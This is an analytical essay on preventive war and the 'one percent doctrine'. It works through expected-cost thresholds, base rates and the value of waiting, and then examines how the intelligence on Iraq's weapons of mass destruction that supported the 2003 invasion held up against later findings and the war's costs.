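Defenders of preventive war can accept all of this arithmetic. Richard Posner, a federal judge known for applying economics to law, argued in *Preventive War* (December 2004) that imminence should not be an absolute condition of going to war. He wrote that a rational government would compare costs and benefits "in the largest sense of these terms". He acknowledged that the likelihood and size of a distant attack are hard to gauge, citing the failure to find weapons in Iraq. But he did not find this objection compelling, because in any preventive war the probability of attack is below one, since the enemy might have changed his mind.

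In Posner's own example, which the sociologist Kieran Healy quoted in a mocking blog post, an adversary has a 0.5 chance of attacking and would inflict a cost of 100, so the expected cost is 50 (Healy, *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold*, 2004). This is an easy case, because few people would object to a low-cost strike against an even chance of disaster. But the same reasoning applies to much smaller chances. Even the mathematician John Allen Paulos, one of Cheney's critics, concedes this in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine* (2006), noting that doctors routinely vaccinate people who have much less than a one percent chance of catching the disease.

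L should arguably also be set higher than the number of deaths. Stern and Wiener observe that people seem to mind one disaster that kills thousands more than the same number of separate deaths, and suggest adding a "catastrophe premium". In the worked example, counting each death in the attack two and a half times would lower the threshold to one percent. But a war that kills 10,000 people is also a mass disaster, so anyone who adds the premium to L should probably add some of it to C.

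The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a false negative, a failure to act against a real threat, and a Senate committee later judged that no earlier intelligence failure had done so much damage. Stern and Wiener also cite the political scientist Peter Feaver's list of eleven cases, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003, in which a WMD programme turned out to be more advanced than the intelligence agencies had thought. An official who remembers those cases has some reason to distrust a reassuring estimate.

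Feaver's list contains only the misses, so it cannot show how often analysts made the opposite mistake. It also concerns programmes, and none of the governments on it has used a nuclear weapon in war. Before the attacks of 2001, the problem was partly that officials did not act on the evidence they had. The president's daily briefing of 6 August had warned that bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States, and the Clinton administration had several times considered striking him but held back, partly for fear of missing him or killing bystanders. The attacks are a good argument for raiding a training camp or strengthening cockpit doors on thin evidence, but they are a weaker argument for an invasion, which costs far more.

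### What the cost of force includes

Stern and Wiener think that advocates of precautionary wars leave out too many of the costs. They say a government must weigh the reduction in the threat and any side benefits, such as freeing a country from a dictator, against the direct costs and any new dangers that force creates.

Suppose, in the worked example, that force itself has a one percent chance of causing the catastrophe, perhaps because the war spreads to a neighbour with nuclear weapons. That adds one percent of 500,000, or 5,000 expected deaths, to the 10,000 from the fighting, and raises the threshold from 2.5 percent to 3.75 percent. An official who treats one percent chances as certainties cannot apply that rule consistently here. Treating catastrophe as certain under inaction would justify a strike, but the same rule makes catastrophe certain under force too, with the deaths from the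 fighting added, and so would rule the strike out.

Stern and Wiener reject the common assumption that the Iraq war was justified if and only if Iraq had the weapons. A war against a real threat may do more harm than the threat itself, and an uncertain threat may be bad enough to outweigh the costs of acting. They allow that even a low probability of Iraqi weapons could have justified action if the likely costs and side effects had been small, but they doubt that anyone in government made a careful estimate, and suspect that such an estimate would have counted against the war.

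Economists' published estimates show how uncertain C can be. Before the invasion, William Nordhaus estimated that the war would cost the United States between $99 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade, depending on how long the fighting lasted and how it affected oil prices. The threshold probability is proportional to C, so it too varies nearly twentyfold across this range. Davis and colleagues, also writing before the war, forecast that it would cause about 35,000 deaths over some thirty years. Stern and Wiener compare this with a later count by Wallsten and Kosec, who found about 32,000 deaths by 2005.

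The Australian economist John Quiggin offers a general explanation for such errors in a blog post, *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004). He argues that estimates always leave out some possible outcomes and that surprises are usually unpleasant, so estimates tend to be too optimistic, especially when people understand the problem poorly. One reader asked why only bad things should be hard to foresee. Another replied that the optimism is a bias in favour of whatever course of action one already wants to take, which is a narrower claim and easier to believe. The day before, Quiggin's *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004) had argued that many planned knockout blows turned into long wars and often ended in defeat, while many dangers passed peacefully when nobody attacked. He gives no count of either, so this is an impression, though Nordhaus likewise found that forecasts of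 the cost of wars are usually too low.

The threshold also depends on whose losses a government counts. Posner's test was about costs and benefits "to the nation". If only 1,000 of the 10,000 people who would die in the worked example belonged to the attacking country, a government that ignored the other 9,000 would have a threshold of 0.25 percent, which Cheney's one percent exceeds. Quiggin thinks the aims of a war must serve the people of the world in general, which would mean counting the other 9,000 as well.

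### A hundred small threats

Like the Washington Monthly reviewer, Paulos worries that many threats can seem to reach one percent, and he adds that military action is terrible and cannot be undone. He gives the example of a young man in a bar who gets a hard stare from a stranger, thinks there is a one percent chance the stranger will shoot him, and shoots first. He also imagines a doctor who orders chemotherapy for a patient with a sore throat and fatigue because the chance of cancer is at least one percent and further tests would take too long.

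These examples are a little unfair to Cheney. Killing a stranger does as much harm as the loss it is meant to prevent, so if the two lives count equally, the threshold is at least 100 percent. Cheney was talking about a loss far greater than the harm most responses would do. The point about numbers still holds. Suppose a government attacks a hundred separate threats, each with the worked example's figures and a one percent chance of being real. On average, one of them is real, and force has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. The hundred wars kill a million people to avert an expected 400,000 deaths, and about ninety-nine of them are false positives, fought against threats that did not exist.

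The blogger Anonymous Liberal (2006) argued in *Applying the "One Percent Doctrine" in a Vacuum* that it wasn't crazy to take a one percent chance of a nuclear explosion very seriously, but that acting against one danger affects the others. Troops in Iraq could not deter North Korea or Iran, and more than four years after Cheney's remark, American ports still inspected only a very small share of shipping containers. A war therefore uses soldiers and money that could have protected against other threats. If Cheney had applied his standard evenly, there would have been a strong case for inspecting more containers, because searching them is cheap compared with an invasion and works against a bomb from any source.

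### Base rates and warning signs

Governments rarely act on a one percent chance alone. They usually have some warning, such as an intercepted message or a suspicious purchase. How much a warning should raise the estimated probability of a threat depends on the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among cases of that kind before considering the particular evidence.

Suppose that one percent of suspected governments are planning an attack, and that a warning sign appears in 90 percent of those cases and 10 percent of the others. Out of a thousand suspected governments, ten are planning an attack, and nine of those show the sign. Of the 990 that are not, 99 also show it. Only nine of the 108 governments that show the sign are planning an attack, so a government that sees the sign in another should put the probability of a planned attack at about 8 percent.

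In the worked example, 8 percent is well above the threshold of 2.5 percent, so the formula recommends force, even though eleven of every twelve wars fought on that evidence would be against a government that was planning no attack. A policy with a high rate of false positives can therefore do more good than harm if the attacks it prevents are terrible enough. But the conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of C. If the war would kill 50,000 people, the threshold is 12.5 percent and the same warning no longer meets it.

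More evidence helps only if it is independent. A second sign of the same quality, from a separate source, would raise the probability from 8 percent to about 45 percent. If the second report merely repeats the first, the probability should stay at 8 percent, even though a file with two reports looks more convincing. If a suspected government does not show the sign, the chance that it is planning an attack falls to about 0.1 percent, a ninth of the original figure. That should reassure an official who treats a one percent chance as a certainty and anything less as negligible.

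Analysts' incentives affect the false alarm rate. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general whom Stern and Wiener cite, described what happened after Israel's intelligence services failed to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War. The country punished those responsible, and analysts learned to give bleak assessments, because they would be heroes if the forecast came true and everyone would be too relieved to complain if it did not. Suppose this habit raises the false alarm rate from 10 to 30 percent. The same warning then implies a probability of about 3 percent, barely above the threshold in the original example, and the people reading it may not know that the rate has changed.

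The base rate is the hardest number to find. *A False Sense of Insecurity* (Regulation, 2004) estimates that terrorists probably killed far fewer people worldwide in the past century than died in many little-noticed civil wars. It concedes that new weapons or tactics could change this. The Strategy was about weapons that terrorists had not yet had, so past attacks are little help in estimating how often a group with a nuclear bomb would use it. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* recommends weighing the harm that preventive action would avert, the likelihood that it will work and its cost, which are the terms of the formula above, but admits that the information is often unavailable. An official who says "one percent" about such a case may only mean "unlikely, but I cannot rule it out". The threshold is still useful then, because it shows how sure the official would have to be to justify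 acting.

### The value of waiting

The simple formula compares striking now with never striking, but a government can usually also wait, learn more and decide later. The commenter dsquared raised this objection to Posner under *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004), a post on the group blog Crooked Timber. Starting a war can't be undone, so a government that does it gives up the chance to wait, and the value of that chance should be counted as part of the cost of striking.

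Suppose that in the worked example the probability that the threat is real is 5 percent, twice the threshold. Striking now averts 20,000 expected deaths and causes 10,000, a net saving of 10,000 lives. Now suppose that the government can instead spend a few months looking for the warning sign described above, and strike only if it appears. The sign has a 14 percent chance of appearing, so expected deaths from war fall to 1,400. The search detects 90 percent of real threats, so this policy averts 18,000 expected deaths. The net saving is 16,600 lives, so waiting is better even though striking at once would have passed the test.

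Delay may give the enemy time to hide or disperse its weapons. In this example, waiting remains the better choice until the delay cuts the chance that force will work from 80 percent to about 51 percent. The calculation would also have to include the risk that the enemy attacks during the delay. Both risks may be much lower in a short wait with inspectors on the ground than in a long wait without them.

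Quiggin thinks that advocates of war exaggerate the danger of waiting. Over a few months, he writes, the threat will either get worse or fade, and the drawback of waiting is that one may have to fight later on less favourable terms. The consequences of a war are much harder to predict. A reader objected that for Bush the uncertainty lay in the status quo, because of what Saddam might be doing with terrorists. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that waiting is predictable, but this uncertainty is also a reason to wait if waiting would show what Saddam was doing.

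Waiting loses its value when it would mean losing the last chance to act. Kenneth Pollack, an analyst whose argument Stern and Wiener quote, said the choice over Iraq was between war now, when the costs might be significant, and war later, when they might be "unimaginable". Lawyers have since developed a similar idea, the last window of opportunity. If this really is the last chance, the government has to choose between striking now and never striking, so the simple formula applies again. The threshold is still 2.5 percent, so the government should strike at a probability of 5 percent but not at 1 percent. Pollack's argument also assumes that war will come sooner or later. If there is a good chance that it never will, the government should multiply the costs of a later war by the probability that it happens.

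### Precaution and probability neglect

Stern and Wiener see the Strategy as an application of the precautionary principle from environmental policy. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions shift the burden of proof, so that a company has to show that its product is safe. The Bush administration did the same to Iraq when it insisted that Saddam prove he had no weapons. It also used similar language to environmental officials. Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said, "If you smell smoke, you don't wait until your house is burning down", in the same year that Bush told the cadets at West Point not to wait for threats to materialise.

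Few people applied the precautionary principle consistently. The Bush administration emphasised scientific uncertainty when it opposed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister and a leading Green, asked for "new and definite findings" before any attack on Iraq, though European Greens objected to such demands in food safety debates. Stern and Wiener expected their comparison to make all sides uncomfortable.

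Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, rejects the strong version of the principle because it gives no guidance. Every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against running risks forbids every choice. The official who faced a one percent chance of catastrophe from striking and another from holding back was in this position. People think the principle guides them because they overlook some of the risks. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who reviewed Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the *London Review of Books*, draws from it the same complaint about Cheney's doctrine, that it takes too little account of the harm a response can do. He applies Sunstein's term "substitute risks", meaning hazards that a precaution creates or increases, to the deaths and civil war that followed the invasion of Iraq.

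*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) argues that when strong emotions are involved, people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. Sunstein distinguishes this from caution. Someone who pays $100 to remove a one in 1,000 chance of losing $900 is very cautious, since the expected loss is only 90 cents, but may be choosing deliberately. Someone who would pay the same $100 whether the chance was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 is ignoring the probability. Sunstein cites experiments by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who found that differences in probability matter relatively little to people once an outcome arouses strong feelings.

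By this standard, a policy of treating a one percent chance as a certainty is probability neglect. Sunstein writes that it is "not fully rational" to treat a one percent chance as equivalent to a 99 percent chance. The objection does not apply to Tenet's milder version of the remark, because officials should investigate such a report in much the same way whether the chance is one percent or 99. Sunstein does not recommend ignoring unlikely disasters. Probability neglect can also lead people to treat a small but real risk as zero, and his *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) describes panic and utter neglect as opposite errors to which the same people are prone.

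He makes one important exception. When nobody can assign a probability, it may be sensible to follow the maximin principle, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied strictly, this principle counts against the one percent doctrine, though it seems to suit the doctrine better than expected losses do, since Cheney's point was that analysis could not settle the matter. In the worked example, the worst outcome of holding back is an attack that kills 500,000 people. The worst outcome of using force is that it fails and the attack comes anyway, for a total of 510,000 deaths. Maximin therefore favours restraint unless force is certain to work and not to backfire. A defender of preventive war has to argue that force makes the catastrophe less likely, which again depends on probabilities.

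American presidents have long required agencies to submit an analysis of costs and benefits before issuing a major health or environmental rule, and a White House office can send the rule back. No comparable body reviewed the case for a war. Stern and Wiener propose one to make sure that officials consider every important consequence, without claiming to calculate an exact figure. Such an office might not be able to stand up to a vice president, but it would at least have to write down an estimate of C.

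### When the suspect is reasoning too

The calculations above treat the probability of a threat as a fact about the enemy for a government to discover, but the enemy is also making decisions and knows that others are watching. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, discusses a reader's worry that adversaries may reason about preemptive attack in much the same way, and so may try to attack first. Political scientists study such problems with game theory, which works out what each side would do if it expected the other to act in its own interest.

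Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, apply it to preventive war. Earlier scholars had held that a state might attack a rival whose fast-growing economy would soon make it too strong. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a government chooses to make. In their model, if the other side can see this choice perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the government from arming. If the investment may go undetected, the government may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. Its adversary knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the government is arming.

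A much simpler game, using the figures from the worked example, shows how this can happen. One government secretly decides whether to build a weapon, which would lead to the loss L, and another decides whether to attack without knowing the first's choice. The first will build if the second is sure not to attack, but will save itself the expense if the second is sure to attack. Neither government can therefore settle on a choice that the other can predict. The chance that the first is building ends up at exactly the second's threshold probability, 2.5 percent, because the second would always attack if it were any higher and never attack if it were any lower. So whenever the second government attacks, the odds are 39 to 1 that there is no weapon.

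If better aircraft then halved the cost of war, the threshold would drop to 1.25 percent and the odds that an attack was a mistake would rise to 79 to 1. Lowering that cost deters more weapons programmes in this game, but a larger share of the attacks then fall on governments that have none. Real governments do not randomise their choices or know each other's costs so exactly, so these numbers are not forecasts. The contrast between visible and hidden weapons is more robust. It suggests that inspections inform the government that fears an attack, make cheating less attractive to the other side, and give an innocent government a way to show its innocence.

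Other models lead to different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions. Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, model the use of force against "rogue" states and conclude that, under certain conditions, it may be proper to extend self-defence beyond imminent attacks. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one is hostile. A hostile rising state has a reason to pretend to be friendly, but limited containment makes pretending less worthwhile, so real cooperation is easier to believe. In the model, this cooperation is a good enough signal to dissuade the declining state from a preventive war, even when it expects to lose a great deal of power. Such a war is rational for the declining state only when it already knows that the rising state's goals are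 incompatible with its own.

A government that fears a hidden arsenal is usually unsure of both its rival's weapons and its rival's intentions. Containment may reveal those intentions, but only if the rival has time to respond, and a rival that can arm in secret may use that time to finish its weapons.

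## What evidence supported the invasion of Iraq, and how did it hold up?

On 25 September 2002, five days after the Strategy went to Congress, Condoleezza Rice said that a government had to be careful with preemptive war and "would want to have very good intelligence". Most of the intelligence about Iraq's weapons turned out to be wrong, and Robert Jervis (2010) quotes her remark at the start of a chapter on Iraq in *Why Intelligence Fails*. Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, had earlier investigated the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution.

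The fullest account of the evidence was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. Several members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, not the White House, requested it in September 2002, when Congress was already debating military action. The agencies wrote it in a great hurry. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of that committee's 2004 report, they had not assessed Iraq's WMD in depth since December 2000 and had never before written an Estimate on them.

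### The October 2002 Estimate

In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies concluded that Iraq had kept up its forbidden programmes in defiance of the United Nations:

- Chemical weapons: Iraq was again making mustard gas and nerve agents. It probably had between 100 and 500 tonnes in stock, though the agencies admitted to having "little specific information" on this.
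- Biological weapons: Iraq had some agents ready, and most parts of the programme were larger than before the 1991 Gulf War. It also had mobile factories that could evade detection. The chances were even that it was working on smallpox.
- Nuclear weapons: Iraq had no bomb and not enough material for one. Most agencies thought it had restarted its programme at about the time UN inspectors left in 1998. It could build a bomb by 2007 to 2009, or within a year if it got the material from abroad.

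Peter King, a Republican congressman, later put the declassified text into the Congressional Record as *Key Judgments* (King, 2003). It lists how confident the agencies were in their main conclusions. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was continuing all its programmes, and moderate confidence in their estimate of when Iraq would have a nuclear weapon. They had low confidence in their answers on when Saddam would use WMD, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether in desperation he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda.

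The intelligence agencies were sure about Iraq's capability but unsure about Saddam's intent. Their best guess was that he was holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of giving Washington a stronger case for war. They expected him to try such attacks if he believed an invasion was about to end his rule. If they were right, a war to remove him was the most likely way to bring about the attack that Bush feared, and that risk should have counted against using force.

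The agencies also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes, because inspectors after the Gulf War had found a nuclear programme far more advanced than any intelligence service had thought. But someone who is confident that an enemy is hiding things will read a lack of evidence as proof of successful concealment.

### The aluminium tubes

The conclusion about Iraq's nuclear programme depended heavily on the country's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb.

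Specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed, judging that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were probably for something else. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research accepted this and thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, because Iraq wanted so many, tested them in ways that did not fit centrifuges and made little effort to hide the purchases. The bureau believed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep the means of building them. But it considered the evidence "inadequate" to show that he had restarted a full programme, and it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

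The Department of Energy nevertheless agreed with the majority that Iraq had restarted its programme. Nobody drafting the Estimate asked why, since the drafters needed only the department's conclusion. Jervis suggests that the department's analysts may have been relying on the African reports, because a technical failure kept them from receiving a CIA cable that discredited those reports. Most other agencies relied on the tubes and put little faith in the reports of African uranium. If Jervis is right, the agencies reached the same conclusion while rejecting each other's main evidence, and a reader who only counted how many agencies agreed would have thought the case much stronger than it was.

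Bush later appointed the WMD Commission, led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, to investigate the failure. Its *Case Study* reports that most agencies misjudged the tubes, which had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts had concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge and had largely set aside what they were best suited for. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". Army experts added to the error by wrongly advising that such tubes were a poor choice for rockets, because they had overlooked the Italian rocket that Iraq was copying.

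### How doubt became a reason for war

The public heard less about these doubts than officials did. The classified Estimate began, "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The CIA's public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), dropped "We judge that" and stated the rest as fact. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines this and the other omitted words. The Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, quotes the CIA paper's claim that all "intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". That claim was defensible if "seeking" only meant wanting, but it gave no sign that the State Department doubted whether Iraq had a real programme.

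Bush made his main case to the American public on 7 October, a few days before Congress voted. In *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio* (Bush, 2002), he said flatly that Iraq "possesses and produces chemical and biological weapons". He admitted he didn't know how close Saddam was to having a nuclear weapon, and argued that this uncertainty was part of the danger: "Well, we don't know exactly, and that's the problem." Before the Gulf War, intelligence agencies had thought Iraq was eight to ten years from a bomb, but inspectors later concluded that it would probably have had one by 1993.

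This was a fair reason to distrust a low estimate. It was weaker evidence about 2002, because inspectors had since spent years in Iraq and, as Bush acknowledged, had dismantled much of the nuclear programme, including three uranium enrichment sites.

The best-known passage in the speech is about the standard of proof. "Facing clear evidence of peril, we cannot wait for the final proof", Bush said, because that proof might be a mushroom cloud. He added that the United States had "every reason to assume the worst". But hardly anyone wanted to wait for a nuclear explosion. A great deal of evidence could be gathered before that point, and Bush was himself asking the UN to send inspectors back with wider powers to look for it. He called waiting "the riskiest of all options" because Saddam would grow stronger, and gave little weight to what the United States might learn in the meantime.

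Bush acknowledged that fighting could be difficult and that a dying regime might try "cruel and desperate measures", but he did not assume the worst about the war. He answered fears that overthrowing Saddam would cause instability by saying that the situation "could hardly get worse" for world security or for the people of Iraq.

Bush also warned that Iraq "could decide on any given day" to give a chemical or biological weapon to terrorists. That was possible, but US intelligence agencies had low confidence in their judgement of whether Saddam would do it, even in desperation.

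Congress used the same reasoning in its resolution authorising force. The version in the House Committee on International Relations' *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution of 2002* (2002) lists Iraq's proven willingness to use WMD, the risk that it would attack the United States or arm terrorists, and the "extreme magnitude of harm" that would follow. It concludes that these "combine to justify action by the United States to defend itself". Like an expected-loss calculation, the clause refers to a probability and a loss, but it gives no figure for either and leaves out the losses war would cause.

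The committee rejected two amendments that would have set stricter conditions for using force. Jim Davis of Florida proposed limiting the authority to the removal of Iraq's WMD. If the UN failed to act, Bush would have had to declare the threat "so grave" that the United States must act alone, whereas the resolution required only a "continuing" threat. This amendment lost by 26 votes to 16. Sherrod Brown of Ohio proposed that Bush first report to Congress on the likely costs of the war, its effect on the economy and the stability of Iraq and the region. That amendment lost by 28 to 12. Opponents of the resolution complained that nobody had proved an imminent threat or a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Both houses passed the resolution within days.

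In November the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm (Turner, *Operation Iraqi Freedom*). Inspectors returned and found no WMD. They found nothing at a site that Western agencies had thought was important for biological weapons, and they saw the aluminium tubes being used in artillery rockets. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, questioned intelligence officials for days about the American evidence before he presented it to the Council on 5 February 2003, but almost all of it was wrong. The invasion began on 19 March.

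The inspectors' failure to find weapons was evidence that Iraq had none, but it was incomplete, since a British inquiry found that they had time to follow up only about half of Britain's leads. The leads they did check were presumably not the worst, so their repeated failures should have made everyone less confident that Iraq had weapons. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, finds it puzzling that neither the American nor the British agencies reassessed their conclusions in the last month before the war, when Saddam was finally cooperating.

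### The legal case for the war

According to Schmitt, in *U.S. Security Strategies*, the US government based its formal legal case mainly on two older Security Council resolutions, not on preemption. Resolution 678 had authorised force against Iraq in 1990, and Resolution 687 had set the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision. The government argued that Iraq had broken those terms and that this allowed other states to use force again.

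Robert Turner, an American law professor, defends this position. He points out that the Council had repeatedly declared Iraq a threat to peace, and argues that unenforced laws do not prevent wars. Schmitt notes the awkwardness of claiming that individual states could enforce the demands of a body that could not itself agree on military action.

If the government's argument was sound, it did not have to show that an Iraqi attack was imminent, or that it had any right to strike first. The war is therefore a poor test of whether the Strategy's doctrine was lawful. It is a better test of the doctrine's reasoning, because Bush and his officials publicly defended the war as a response to a hidden and growing danger. Iraq was unusual even in this respect, because it had taken on a duty to prove that it had disarmed when it accepted the ceasefire. That gave some basis for demanding that Saddam show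 his innocence, but most governments suspected of having WMD have accepted no such duty.

### What investigators found

After the invasion, the Pentagon and the CIA sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to the CIA. The WMD Commission compared the group's findings with the Estimate and concluded, "These assessments were all wrong." The agencies had been right about little besides the range of Iraq's missiles.

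| Subject | The Estimate, October 2002 | The Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Restarted, in most agencies' view | No attempt to restart it after 1991 |
| Aluminium tubes | For centrifuges, in most agencies' view | Best explained by 81-millimetre rockets |
| Biological weapons | Agents available and mobile factories in use | No evidence of stockpiles or mobile factories |
| Chemical weapons | Production resumed, probably 100 to 500 tonnes in stock | No substantial stockpiles or credible signs of production after 1991 |
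| Missiles | Some with ranges over the UN limit | Correct |

Some of the group's findings were awkward for critics of the war. Charles Duelfer, who led it in its later stages, told the Senate that Saddam's first aim after 1991 was to end UN sanctions and that he planned to resume developing WMD once they were gone (PBS, 2004). Bush took this as vindication, saying that Saddam had been "a real risk" and that "after 9/11 that was a risk we could not afford to take". Democrats replied that the threat had been diminishing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*.

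Duelfer's finding lends some support to both sides, but more to the case for waiting. If Saddam's plans depended on the end of sanctions, then sanctions were holding him back, and the United States could veto any Security Council resolution to lift them. Supporters of the war reasonably worried that other countries would stop enforcing the sanctions, but even then the United States would have had years to act rather than weeks.

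Three official inquiries examined what had gone wrong, though only the British one looked closely at how political leaders had used the intelligence. The Senate committee's 2004 report found that many of the agencies' conclusions were "not supported by the intelligence" and blamed "groupthink". The WMD Commission, reporting in 2005, blamed poor intelligence collection and analysis. It accepted that Saddam's past behaviour made it reasonable to suspect he had weapons, but criticised the agencies for failing to say how little evidence they had.

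The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 on Britain's part in the war. Its main finding was that the invasion began before diplomacy was exhausted: "Military action was therefore not a last resort." Jervis agrees but asks whether diplomacy ever is exhausted, since a state can always go on negotiating, even after an attack. He also thinks that more inspections would have come closer to the truth without ever proving that Saddam had disarmed. Within months, they might still have produced enough good evidence to satisfy a government that did not require proof.

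### What the war cost

Before the war, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $9 billion to $13 billion to send troops to the Gulf, $6 billion to $9 billion a month to fight, $1 billion to $4 billion a month to occupy Iraq, and $5 billion to $7 billion to bring the troops home. It declined to estimate how long the fighting or occupation would last. Bush's economic adviser Lawrence Lindsey put the total at $100 billion to $200 billion. Some outside estimates that included rebuilding the country exceeded $300 billion.

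American troops stayed until December 2011. At the CBO's monthly rates, two months of fighting and about 103 months of occupation would have cost between $130 billion and $450 billion. In 2014, Amy Belasco of the Congressional Research Service calculated that Congress had provided $815 billion for Iraq, including money for aid, diplomacy and some medical care for veterans. In *The Three Trillion Dollar War* (2008), Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes had estimated a much higher cost by including veterans' future care and the effects on the American economy. The early forecasts were wrong partly because the CBO's monthly rates were too low, but more because the war lasted so long.

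Deaths are harder to count. Iraq Body Count, a research project that compiles civilian deaths from violence out of news reports and official records, has documented about 200,000 since 2003, including those in the later war against Islamic State. This is a minimum, since many deaths never reach a newspaper or a morgue. Other researchers asked a sample of households who had died and scaled up the answers:

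- The Iraq Family Health Survey, with more than 9,000 households, estimated about 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006.
- Burnham and colleagues (2006), in *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq*, estimated about 655,000 excess deaths by July 2006, meaning deaths above the number expected at the pre-war rate. They had surveyed fewer than 2,000 households, and other researchers strongly criticised their sampling.
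- Hagopian and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, estimated about 405,000 excess deaths by mid-2011, from a sample of 2,000 households. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 48,000 to 751,000.

These figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things over different periods. Even the Family Health Survey's estimate, which covers only violent deaths in about the first three years of the war, is more than four times the 35,000 deaths over about thirty years that Davis and colleagues had forecast beforehand.

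Such errors change the threshold probability a great deal. In the worked example, force had an 80 percent chance of averting an attack that would kill 500,000 people. If the war would kill 35,000, the attack must be almost 9 percent likely to justify it. At 151,000 deaths the threshold is 38 percent, and at 405,000 it is just over 100 percent, so even a certain attack would not justify the war. A defender of the war could reply that Saddam might have killed many more Iraqis had he stayed in power, which a comparison with the pre-war death rate does not capture. That would lower the war's net death toll, though nobody can measure by how much.

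The intelligence agencies had warned that governing Iraq after an invasion would be difficult and that the war might increase support for terrorists. They also consistently said there was no good evidence of a working alliance between Saddam and al-Qaeda. Jervis notes that their judgements were more accurate when they went against the administration's policy than when they supported it, though he says this may be a coincidence. Officials relied on the agencies' mistaken judgements about the weapons but made little use of their accurate warnings about the consequences of the war.

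### Weak analysis

The agencies had very few sources inside Iraq, and some of the sources they did have were lying. Almost everything they believed about mobile biological factories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence would not let Americans question him, and the one American who met him had doubts about him. The Estimate and Powell's speech also used claims from another source after officials had already identified him as a fabricator.

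Analysts often could not tell how many sources they had, because the descriptions of those sources were vague and sometimes varied between reports. The WMD Commission found that a steady run of articles in the president's daily briefing gave an impression of growing evidence even when all the reports came from one source. As the earlier calculation showed, a second report should raise the estimated probability only if it is independent of the first.

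The commission's most serious charge was that analysts had "shifted the burden of proof" and demanded evidence that Iraq did not have WMD. They treated Iraqi deception as a fact rather than a theory. In one memo that Jervis quotes, the CIA argued that years of fruitless UN searches for biological weapons factories "indicate they are well hidden". The failed searches should have made the factories seem less likely to exist.

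Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, ran Iraq's military industries before defecting in 1995. Bush cited the defection in his Cincinnati speech because it had forced Iraq to admit to making large amounts of anthrax. He did not mention that Kamel had also said Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological weapons. Jervis cannot explain why the intelligence agencies paid so little attention to this claim, or why the later inquiries did not investigate why they had.

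All the same, Jervis doubts that good analysts would have found the truth, because it was so odd. Saddam had got rid of his weapons but wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have some. His scientists could not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid to tell him. Nobody, including opponents of the war, proposed anything like this before the invasion. Governments that opposed the invasion also believed Saddam had active programmes.

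Jervis therefore thinks that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without changing their conclusion. The evidence was good enough to win a civil suit against Saddam, he writes, where a claim need only be more likely than not, but the agencies presented it as if it would stand up in a criminal trial. Charles Wolf, an economist who supported the war, argued in a July 2003 newspaper article, included in his book *Looking Backward and Forward* (2008), that an estimate of probability can be sound even if the less likely outcome turns out to be true. This is correct, but it is a poor defence of an Estimate that expressed high confidence based on sources like Curveball.

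### Political pressure

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any of the intelligence agencies' judgements, though many people believe that the agencies told Bush what he wanted to hear. Robert Jervis, who at first suspected that pressure had influenced them, came to agree with the Commission for the most part. The CIA had misread the aluminium tubes in the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure, and foreign services made similar mistakes without it. The agencies also resisted heavy pressure to link Saddam to al-Qaeda, which suggests that they could have resisted it over weapons too.

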